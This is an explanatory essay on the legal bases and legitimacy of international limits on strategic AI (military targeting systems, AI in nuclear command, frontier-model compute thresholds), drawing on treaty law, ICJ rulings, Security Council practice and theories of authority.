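# Who may set international limits on strategic AI, and how the limits could bind all states equally

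## What would be limited, and what authority and equality mean here

Strategic AI is artificial intelligence that bears directly on a state's military, intelligence or economic power. It includes weapons that pick their own targets, software that helps officers plan strikes, and the most capable general-purpose models, which private companies build and sell mostly to civilian customers. Diplomats have discussed limits on the weapons for more than a decade, and on the other systems mainly since 2023. No body has undisputed authority to impose a limit on every state. As of late 2026, there are only a handful of UN resolutions, a European statute and some understandings between leaders.

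What the newest of those understandings limits depends heavily on its wording. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" the AI makes, and the AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing a single truck, while the second would not, and might cover little beyond the opening of a campaign or the launch of a nuclear weapon.

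### Three things a limit could cover

Weapons and targeting systems have the longest diplomatic history. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but states disagree about this definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that also *identify* targets, because a broader one might include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word would exclude too many weapons.

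Much of the AI now used in targeting falls outside the definition because it advises people and does not fire weapons. The clearest current example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video and satellite imagery for American commanders. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) relays defence officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign that began in February 2026. That is about one target every three minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that Maven helped to choose the weapons. These figures and descriptions come from the officials who ran the campaign, so they are poor evidence of Maven's accuracy, but they leave little doubt about the scale of its use.

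A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider test that would. Under this test, stricter oversight would apply to any system that cannot function without machine learning and that, with some degree of autonomy, decides or advises on the use of lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. The drawback is that the test also covers staff work and planning, which armed forces are even less willing to open to outsiders than their weapons.

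Nuclear command is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that AI could change how the United States processes, verifies and presents this information as it modernises the network. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, lists the dangers: less time to respond, distorted judgement, and false outputs that could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

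What would be limited again depends on the wording. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control *the decision to use* nuclear weapons, while the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the whole command network. Suppose an AI system misreads a sensor and reports an incoming strike, and a president, with minutes to think, orders retaliation. The order would be consistent with the Chinese and American affirmation, since a human decided. Whether it also met the Assembly's demand would depend on how humans had overseen the sensor system. The Assembly adopted its text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

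A limit could also apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It could restrict their training (whether anyone may build a model of a given size, and under what precautions) or their use. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (a potential for large-scale harm). Bruun and colleagues describe the accompanying code of practice, which directs developers to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary. By January 2026 most large American developers had signed it, Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had joined.

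### Training compute and thresholds

A rule about training needs some way to say which models it covers, and regulators have mostly reached for training compute. To train a model, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters, while it works through an enormous body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a common rule of thumb is:

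training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish the job in about 17 days.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the example is below that threshold, but doubling its training text would put it above. A compute threshold appeals to treaty writers because developers can calculate the number before training starts, and because large amounts of compute require chips and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of counting. But as training methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations,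 so a threshold that covers the dangerous models this year may miss equally capable ones later. A threshold also does nothing about Maven or an early-warning system, where the danger comes from what people use the software for, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

### Why these are harder to limit than most weapons

Arms control has dealt with civilian technology before. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs both need uranium, but most power reactors run on fuel enriched to about 5 per cent and bombs generally use material at around 90, and an inspector can measure the difference. Nobody has a comparable measurement that separates a civilian AI model from a military one. This dual-use problem is acute in AI, where Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small. Their survey of military systems includes Defense Llama, which the American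 company Scale AI built, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both adapt Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, so an inspector checking Meta's files at release would have found no weapon.

Inspecting the finished weapon may not help much either. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, points out that adding AI need not change a weapon's physical signature, and that many systems switch between AI and non-AI modes. She also warns against treating "military AI" as a single category, like ballistic missiles, or as something that only armed forces have. The Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 asks states to apply its principles in their military organisations. Rosen reads this as excluding the Central Intelligence Agency, even when it uses AI to pick targets for military action.

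International institutions nonetheless treat civilian and military AI separately. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can address only non-military uses, while states discuss autonomous weapons in other forums. A single model can fall under both categories or neither, depending on who buys it.

Treaties bind states, and a company that builds strategic AI ordinarily meets a treaty's demands through its own government's law. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still hold the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out what they agree, however many companies take part. That seems right about making rules, but it is less reassuring about carrying them out, since a government may depend on the firm it has to restrain. The US government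 owns Maven, but Palantir developed it, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the company's AI now forms the programme's operational backbone. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has publicly argued that the West should have capabilities the rest of the world lacks. A government that signed a limit on targeting software would have to impose it on a supplier with commercial and political reasons to oppose it.

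AI also changes so quickly that a treaty listing forbidden capabilities by name would probably be out of date before enough states had ratified it. A missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, and a new engine takes years of work and visible tests, whereas a software update can change overnight what a drone recognises. Developers replace their leading models several times a year. Military adoption is fast as well. In August 2025 the Marine Corps had a Maven licence for particular commands on one secret network, and by October 2026 every command in the service could use it. By contrast, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has been at work since 2017.

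### Power, authority and legitimacy

Proposals to limit AI often treat a state's power to impose limits as if it were the authority to do so. Power is the ability to make others do something, or to stop them. Authority is the right to make rules that others are bound to follow. A claim to authority is legitimate if it is justified by stated moral or political standards.

American controls on chip exports show the difference between power and authority. Bessent said in the same November interview that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Earlier that week, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten the restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Washington has both power and authority over Nvidia, an American company bound by American law, but only power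 over a Chinese laboratory that wants to rent chips in a third country.

If the laboratory finds another supplier and trains its model on Chinese-made chips, it escapes American pressure but breaks no rule that it was bound to obey. This kind of power also lasts only as long as the alternatives are worse. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. A state may still have good reasons to refuse a sale, and refusing is normally within its rights, but it does not follow that controlling the supply gives it a right to set the buyers' rules.

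A body can have legal authority and still lack legitimacy. If the buyers signed a treaty that let a board of chip-exporting states set ceilings on everyone's training compute, the board would have legal authority. Its legitimacy could still be questioned if the buyers signed only because they feared losing their chips, if the people affected had no say, or if the exporters broke the ceilings themselves.

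The General Assembly is in nearly the opposite position from Washington. It can claim wide support for its demand about nuclear command, but it cannot compel a nuclear-armed state to do anything, and a resolution of this kind is not legally binding. Even so, the prospect of authority worries some governments. In a companion resolution on military AI, adopted by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations, the Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges. The United States objected that such a text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

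### What equality could mean

Sovereign equality is the principle that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or strength. Nauru and the United States each have one vote in the General Assembly for this reason. States with equal standing can still agree to unequal duties. Formal equality is narrower and means that the same rule, in the same words, applies to every state. Differentiated obligations are duties that differ between groups of states under one agreement. The standard example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to all its other members.

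Governments use whichever idea of equality suits their position. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, told the UN in October 2026 that disarmament needs a universal and non-discriminatory framework (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), a report on the Shenzhen meeting, mentions that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. Both arguments apply easily to AI. A worldwide ceiling on training compute, identical for all countries, would not constrain most of them today, because they have no developer near it. It would also let the leaders keep the models they had already trained while holding everyone else below them.

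A limit can treat everyone equally in three senses: the same rule applies to all states, all states face the same enforcement, and all people get the same protection. Enforcement can be unequal even when the rule is the same, because a country that makes the world's chips can cut off a weak state that breaks the limit, while the weak state has no comparable way to punish the chipmaker for doing the same.

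The answer to that last question can be bad even when the answers to the other two are good. Suppose a treaty requires every state to test its targeting software before use, and inspectors apply the rule equally to strong and weak states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in tropical or East Asian settings. Every government could then comply fully, yet the software could be more likely to mistake a driver's lorry for a military vehicle in Mindanao than in Bavaria.

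Anyone designing such a limit must first find a legal basis for it and test whether the rule-maker is legitimate. They must then choose where to negotiate, who will administer the result, and whether to start with the leading powers. After that, they must draft a rule that binds strong and weak states alike, and then provide for inspection, enforcement and the protection of people of every nationality.

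## Finding a legal basis for the limit

A state may arm itself as it likes unless it has accepted a rule to the contrary. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles legal disputes between states, held this in 1986 in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's ports. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and proof of aggressive intent. The Court declined to examine that charge, holding that the only limits on a state's level of armaments are "such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle is "valid for all States without exception".

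The ruling protected a small state from a large one, but it would equally protect the United States or China from a limit on AI that they had not accepted. Anyone proposing such a limit therefore has to show where the acceptance comes from. The words "or otherwise" leave room for sources other than a treaty on AI. Every member of the UN, for instance, agreed on joining to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The principle also applies to the weapons a state has, and the law on how states use them is much stricter. International law already bans bombing a crowded market with an AI-guided drone, for example, while a ceiling on training compute would need the acceptance of every affected state.

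One rule shows how the possible legal bases differ: no state may let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. "Decide" has the narrow meaning here that China and the United States gave it in 2024, so AI could still process radar data, but a human would have to order the launch. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If a legal basis leaves out any of these states, the rule will not cover that state's missiles.

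### Treaties

A treaty is the most direct way to record acceptance, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 contains the general rules. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). It creates no obligations for other states without their consent (Article 34), which they must give expressly and in writing (Article 35). The chapter *Article 34* in a scholarly commentary on the Convention traces the rule on non-parties to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. The main qualification is that a treaty rule can come to bind non-parties as custom (Article 38).

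States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. A launch ban with 180 parties would have the same defect if none of those nine joined.

Even a state that joins a treaty can attach a reservation, which excludes or alters a particular duty, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Reservations are reciprocal under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention. If the United States exempted its intelligence agencies from a limit on targeting software, China could treat its own as exempt to the same extent in its dealings with the United States.

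A party can also withdraw from a treaty. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause, often with a short notice period. The NPT requires three months. Such short notice gives little protection against a state that wants to build a reactor, and even less against one that wants to train a model, which may take only a few weeks. A government could give notice, have its data and chips ready when the three months end, and finish training the forbidden model before the other parties had agreed on a response.

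Amending a treaty is a bigger problem for AI than for most weapons. Suppose a treaty sets a compute threshold, and the parties later lower it because developers have learned to do more with less compute. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it unless the original treaty provides otherwise, so some parties would be held to the new threshold and others to the old one. To avoid this, the treaty should provide from the start that changes to the threshold bind every party. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has such a provision, which lets a qualified majority tighten the schedules for chemicals already covered. States that join accept this procedure and cannot reject individual changes, although they can still withdraw.

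How long a treaty takes to come into force depends partly on how many states must ratify it. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The Vienna Convention took much longer. According to the United Nations record of the conference, the General Assembly decided in December 1966 to convene it, with sessions planned for 1968 and 1969, but the Convention took effect only in 1980. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years later. A launch ban that needed all nine nuclear-armed states would let any of them, including North Korea, delay it indefinitely. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention partly addresses this problem by letting states agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications.

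Pressure to sign does not usually make a treaty invalid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. A threat to withhold chips is probably not "force" in that sense, so a small country that signed a compute ceiling to keep its supply of chips would probably be bound by it.

A government can also accept a legal duty without negotiating. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests through public statements by its president and ministers. The statements had legal force because France had shown an intention to be bound. That condition is hard to meet, and in the Nicaragua case the Court treated Nicaragua's promises to the Organization of American States as a political pledge. The Chinese and American affirmation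 of 2024 also looks more like a political pledge, since neither government presented it as a legal commitment. To create a legal duty, each nuclear-armed government could simply announce, in plainly legal terms, that it undertakes never to let an AI system decide a nuclear launch. This could take days, but the other governments would have no say over the wording and no agreed way to check compliance.

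### Customary law

Customary international law can bind states that have not signed a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, says in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* that a rule of custom requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Armies generally salute flags, for example, but this is not customary law because no state thinks international law requires it.

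In the Nicaragua case, the United States had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice with a reservation that excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties, and the Court found that the reservation covered this dispute. The Court could still decide Nicaragua's claims under customary law, because a customary principle keeps its force even when states have also written it into a treaty. Similarly, under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty remains subject to any duty it would have had without the treaty.

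A state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting while the rule is still forming, but not afterwards. It must object clearly, make the objection known to other states and maintain it. This persistent objector rule favours governments with large legal departments that follow every negotiation, and these are often the governments that a limit on strategic AI would most need to bind. Objecting does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart, but no rule on AI is close to having that status.

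Powerful states may have an advantage at an earlier stage as well. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice (1969) decided which rules governed the division of the seabed between West Germany and its neighbours, Denmark and the Netherlands. The neighbours wanted to use equidistance, which draws the boundary at equal distances from the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inward, this method would have left West Germany with a small share. The court held that West Germany was not bound by the 1958 convention that contained the method, which it had not ratified, and that equidistance had not become customary law, even though states had used it in many other places.

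Before reaching that result, they explained what a treaty rule would need in order to become custom quickly. A short period is no bar in itself, but state practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests are "specially affected". This makes sense for the seabed, since a landlocked country has little practice to offer. For AI, it could give the few states with frontier developers something close to a veto over new custom. If the United States and China both kept using a kind of targeting software that every other state had renounced, their lawyers would have a serious argument that no rule had formed.

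The argument depends on who counts as specially affected. Targeting software affects a village under the drones at least as much as it affects the company that sells it. Smaller states have made similar claims before. Nauru argued in a written submission on nuclear weapons that the law of neutrality covers damage that a weapon used in one state causes in another, and the Court later confirmed that neutrality applies to international armed conflicts whatever the weapons. If "specially affected" includes states that might suffer from a machine's mistaken launch, their practice and protests should count alongside those of the states with missiles. The Court has never settled how far the phrase extends, so a drafter should not rely on either a broad or a narrow reading.

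### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons

The nearest precedent for a customary limit on strategic AI is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. It does not bind states but carries great weight. The General Assembly had asked the Court in December 1994 whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises it, and by eleven votes to three that there is no comprehensive and universal prohibition.

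The International Court of Justice (1996) explained that a weapon is unlawful only if a rule prohibits it, so the missing authorisation did not make nuclear weapons unlawful. A government that wants to put AI into its command system can therefore ask its critics to name the rule against it. The judges first looked for a rule against nuclear weapons in treaties. They found agreements that restricted the possession, testing and deployment of these weapons, and regional agreements that restricted their use. They concluded that these agreements might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

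The Court then looked for a customary rule. Opponents of nuclear weapons pointed out that no state had used one since 1945. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify their use had fortunately not arisen, and that they had always reserved the right. Because states were deeply divided on what fifty years of non-use meant, the Court could not find a shared belief in a legal duty. States could give the same reply on AI. If no government has yet let a machine decide a launch, that may show only prudence, or distrust of the software. In a 2022 paper for the NPT's review conference, France, Britain and the United States undertook to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, but they presented this as a continuation of their policy. A policy is evidence of state practice, which becomes evidence of custom when governments also say that the law requires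 it.

On the last and hardest point the Court split seven to seven, and its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie. The Court answered that nuclear use would "generally" be contrary to the law of war, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against this answer included the three who had rejected the finding that no universal ban existed, so not all seven thought nuclear use acceptable. Shi Jiuyong of China, who voted for the answer, warned in a separate declaration that giving undue weight to the practice of the nuclear powers would be contrary to sovereign equality.

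The gap the judges left covers the situation in which an automated launch is most tempting. A government that fears a first strike would destroy its leadership might want a machine to retaliate when nobody is alive to do so, and it would call this a matter of survival. The 1996 opinion neither endorses nor rules out that argument.

The judges also agreed unanimously that there is a duty to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice had already held in the North Sea cases that a duty to negotiate requires meaningful talks, in which no party insists on its own position without considering any change. Thirty years after the nuclear opinion, there is still no treaty that would disarm the nuclear powers. Even if a court found a duty to negotiate about AI, it would be a weak substitute for a limit.

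### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind states much faster than a treaty or custom can. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all 193 current members agree to accept and carry out its decisions, even if they have no seat on the Council or voted against the decision. Article 39 lets the Council determine that there is a threat to the peace and decide what measures to take. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

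The Council has used these powers to limit states' weapons. It ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes in 1991, and North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons in 2006. These orders are consistent with the Nicaragua judgment if joining the UN counts as acceptance. But the Council was responding to a war and a nuclear test, and each order was aimed at one country.

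The Council twice went further and made general rules for every state. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Several of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified, so the Council imposed on every state obligations that most had not yet accepted by treaty. Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush called for it. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials and exports.

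Critics said that the Council had exceeded its mandate. They argued that the Charter made it a police force that deals with particular crises, not a legislature that issues permanent rules about a general danger. The Charter's text on armaments seems to support them. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for formulating *plans* for a system to regulate armaments, which it then submits to the members, and this would be an odd provision if the Council could simply impose the system. Critics also objected that fifteen governments should not write laws for all the others. Pakistan, which was on the Council in 2004, made that complaint in the debate on resolution 1540 and then voted for the resolution. India declared that it would not accept a reading of the resolution that imposed duties from treaties it had not joined.

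Defenders of the resolutions start from Article 39, which leaves the Council to determine what threatens the peace and does not limit it to particular countries or events. The measures listed in Article 41, such as trade embargoes, are examples, so nothing rules out ordering states to pass laws. Defenders can also point out that both votes were unanimous, that nearly every state has since reported to the Council on how it carries out resolution 1540, and that no international court has held either resolution invalid.

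That reply is convincing for a narrow rule that fills an urgent gap, especially one that most states are willing to follow anyway. It is less convincing for a standing limit on what states' own armed forces may have, because Article 26 points towards a plan for such limits that members are free to reject. Both resolutions dealt mainly with terrorists and other private actors, and resolution 1540 expressly left rights and duties under the NPT unchanged. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises are also the Council's permanent members, and they gave up none of their weapons. A Council rule requiring all states to license the training of frontier models, so that no private group could build one unsupervised, would resemble these precedents, but a ceiling on the American or Chinese government's own models would not.

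The Security Council's voting rules are the other difficulty. Under Article 27, a non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no opposing vote from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision. Once adopted, a decision binds the five as fully as any other state, because Article 25 does not exempt them. But each of them can veto a text that goes against its interests, so the rules that pass tend to describe what the five already do or to restrict other states. The other ten members can block a text only if at least seven of them withhold their votes.

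The veto can also keep a rule in force after it has stopped making sense. Ending a Council resolution that has no expiry date takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block. Without an end date, a compute threshold that suited the United States in 2027 could remain after every other government had stopped supporting it.

The launch ban is one of the few limits on strategic AI that the Council might adopt. In the statements of 2022 and 2024, four of the five permanent members accepted some form of human control over nuclear decisions. Russia's position is the least certain, and none of the five supported the General Assembly's broader demand in 2025. If the five agreed on a short text, it could bind all nine nuclear-armed states within weeks, including North Korea, which would probably never ratify a treaty. But five nuclear powers would then have written a rule they already followed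 and imposed it on India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which could not refuse it. The permanent members could also veto any attempt to enforce the rule against themselves.

### The General Assembly

All 193 members have a vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto. Article 11 of the Charter lets the Assembly consider general principles of cooperation for peace, including those on disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and make *recommendations* about them to the members, the Security Council or both. The Charter has no equivalent of Article 25 that would oblige members to follow these recommendations. The Assembly's binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. A resolution on AI can pass in a single autumn session because governments that are outvoted remain free to ignore it.

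The Assembly can still start processes that lead to binding law, as it did when it called the conference that produced the Vienna Convention. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) recalls that the Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Five months later the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control over atomic power. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected the plan, and the Assembly could not override it. Chesterman argues for global "red lines" on AI and expects that they will also depend on the choices of states, as well as on enforcement.

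Resolutions can also serve as evidence of custom. In the 1996 opinion the International Court of Justice said this depends on a resolution's content, the conditions of its adoption and whether states regard it as law. The Assembly had declared nuclear weapons illegal in a long series of resolutions since 1961. The judges thought these fell short of establishing a customary ban, because several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. They also found evidence against a ban in the texts. In the 1961 resolution the Assembly had argued at length from general principles that nuclear weapons were illegal, which would have been unnecessary if a specific rule had existed. In later resolutions it asked states to conclude a convention on the subject, which implied that there was still no such rule.

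By these standards, the Assembly's 2025 demand for human control of nuclear command is weak evidence of custom, since no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A text limited to the launch decision would have a better chance of attracting some of them. Its drafters should avoid also calling for a new treaty, and should write that states *recall* an existing obligation, if enough governments are prepared to say so. A unanimous vote for that wording would be stronger evidence in court than repeated divided votes for a more demanding text.

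The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which Article 96 of the Charter allows on any legal question. The last nuclear opinion took about nineteen months. The Court refused a similar request from the World Health Organization because the legality of nuclear weapons was outside that agency's competence. A specialised UN agency that works on telecommunications or education could be refused for the same reason if it asked about military AI. One risk is that the Court might find no rule against automated launch, and any government that wanted such a system could then cite the opinion.

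### Law that already applies

Some limits bind states without any new acceptance. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants and forbids them to cause unnecessary suffering. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the fundamental rules bind all states, whether or not they have ratified the conventions that contain them. It also held that the rules cover nuclear weapons, even though most of the rules are older, because humanitarian law applies to new and future weapons as fully as to old ones. An army therefore cannot defend an unlawful strike on the grounds that states drafted the Geneva Conventions before anyone had imagined its AI software.

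Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, argues that the old rules are insufficient because they were designed for weapons under human control. He doubts that current AI can judge context well enough to distinguish civilians from fighters, and he worries that nobody may be answerable when a fully autonomous system gets it wrong. He proposes combining national regulation and non-binding technical standards with bans on a few high-risk uses, and his main example is autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

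Mark Klamberg, a law professor at Stockholm University, is more hopeful about the existing rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that engineers could program distinction and proportionality into military AI, with people continuously checking the formulas. Armed forces could also add limits for AI to their rules of engagement (their internal instructions on when to fight), and states could negotiate a new treaty, though he warns that new international regulations may come too slowly. The hard part of his proposal is proportionality, which requires judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no agreed formula for a human commander to make that judgment, let alone a machine.

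Existing law also requires many states to check new weapons before they use them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

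A review of this kind requires few resources and happens early enough to change a design. But each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result or even admit that a review took place. AI makes review harder because an update can change how a system behaves after it has passed. A careful state would repeat the review after every significant change, although Article 36 does not explicitly require this. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, is a means or method of warfare.

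None of this applies to training a frontier model for civilian customers, because the law of war governs how states fight. The closest general rule comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Under that rule, a government that knew a company's model was about to be used in an attack on a foreign power grid might have to act. But a ceiling on compute would still need a treaty or a Council decision.

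Most of the launches that an AI system might wrongly order would be illegal under existing law. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence only in response to an armed attack, so a state could not use it to justify a missile fired because software mistook a flock of birds for warheads, whether a person or a machine gave the order. The law is much less clear on whether a state may delegate the launch decision to AI. Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which lawyers can read as meaning human beings. However, Britain and France declared on ratifying it that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons, and the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. China, Russia and North Korea are the only other nuclear-armed states, and the 1996 opinion did not settle whether the new rules cover their nuclear weapons.

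## Testing whether a rule-maker is legitimate

A rule's legal basis determines whether it binds a state in law, but whether the state ought to obey depends on who made the rule and how. Suppose the Security Council ordered every state to stop companies from training a model above a compute threshold until outside inspectors had approved the companies' precautions. The order would bind Brazil under the UN Charter, but Brazil's government could still ask why it ought to obey a body on which five other governments have a permanent seat and a veto and it has neither.

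*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) separates two meanings of legitimacy that people often confuse in such disputes. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. A good opinion poll could establish whether people hold this belief, but establishing whether the belief is correct requires an argument.

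An institution with the right to rule gives others a reason to follow its rules whatever they think of a particular one. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to joining a club, where a member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks pointless. This matters for AI because governments will disagree about where to set a compute threshold. If only the governments that agreed with the threshold complied, it would hardly limit anyone.

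Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. Governments disagree about what distribution of AI would be just, and if each supported only institutions that met its own ideal, they would have no institution through which to improve matters.

### The consent of states

On the traditional view, an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent, through the recognised procedures of international law. This makes legitimacy much the same as legality. The view appeals to small countries because a group of large states cannot impose a rule on them merely to suit itself.

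Many governments do not represent the people they consent for. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot make a rule-maker legitimate by consenting to it, because the government itself is not legitimate. If a military junta signs a treaty that lets governments use AI to track dissidents, its signature is not evidence that the dissidents agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* questions more generally why a state's duty to comply with a rule should depend on its agreement, if the rule could prevent a war provided that all states complied.

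Even a democracy's consent can mean little when it has too much to lose by refusing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democratic state can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization, because it would lose too much. A small country that accepted a compute ceiling to keep its supply of chips would be in the same position, and its signature would do little to show that the ceiling was justified.

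Defenders of consent can reply that requiring every state to agree still restrains the strong, whatever one thinks of particular governments. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this requirement would also give every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states, which are the majority in most multilateral bodies, usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. American chip controls are an example of a powerful state acting outside institutions, since the buyers have no vote on them.

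Buchanan and Keohane therefore keep a weaker version of the consent requirement. They presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the *ongoing* consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A few refusals would not make it illegitimate, and an objection from a democracy fighting an unjust war would not discredit a body set up to restrain such wars. They suggest that states could keep their consent current by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. This would be useful for AI, since a government that accepted a threshold in 2027 may know little about the models it will cover in 2032. But every renewal would also give a dissatisfied power a convenient moment to leave.

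### Raz and the service conception

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authority does not have to rest on consent. He calls his account the service conception, because an authority earns its position by what it does for those who follow it. His central test starts from the reasons that already apply to someone, such as a reason not to endanger the neighbours. An authority is legitimate on a subject if that person would act on those reasons better by treating its directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement.

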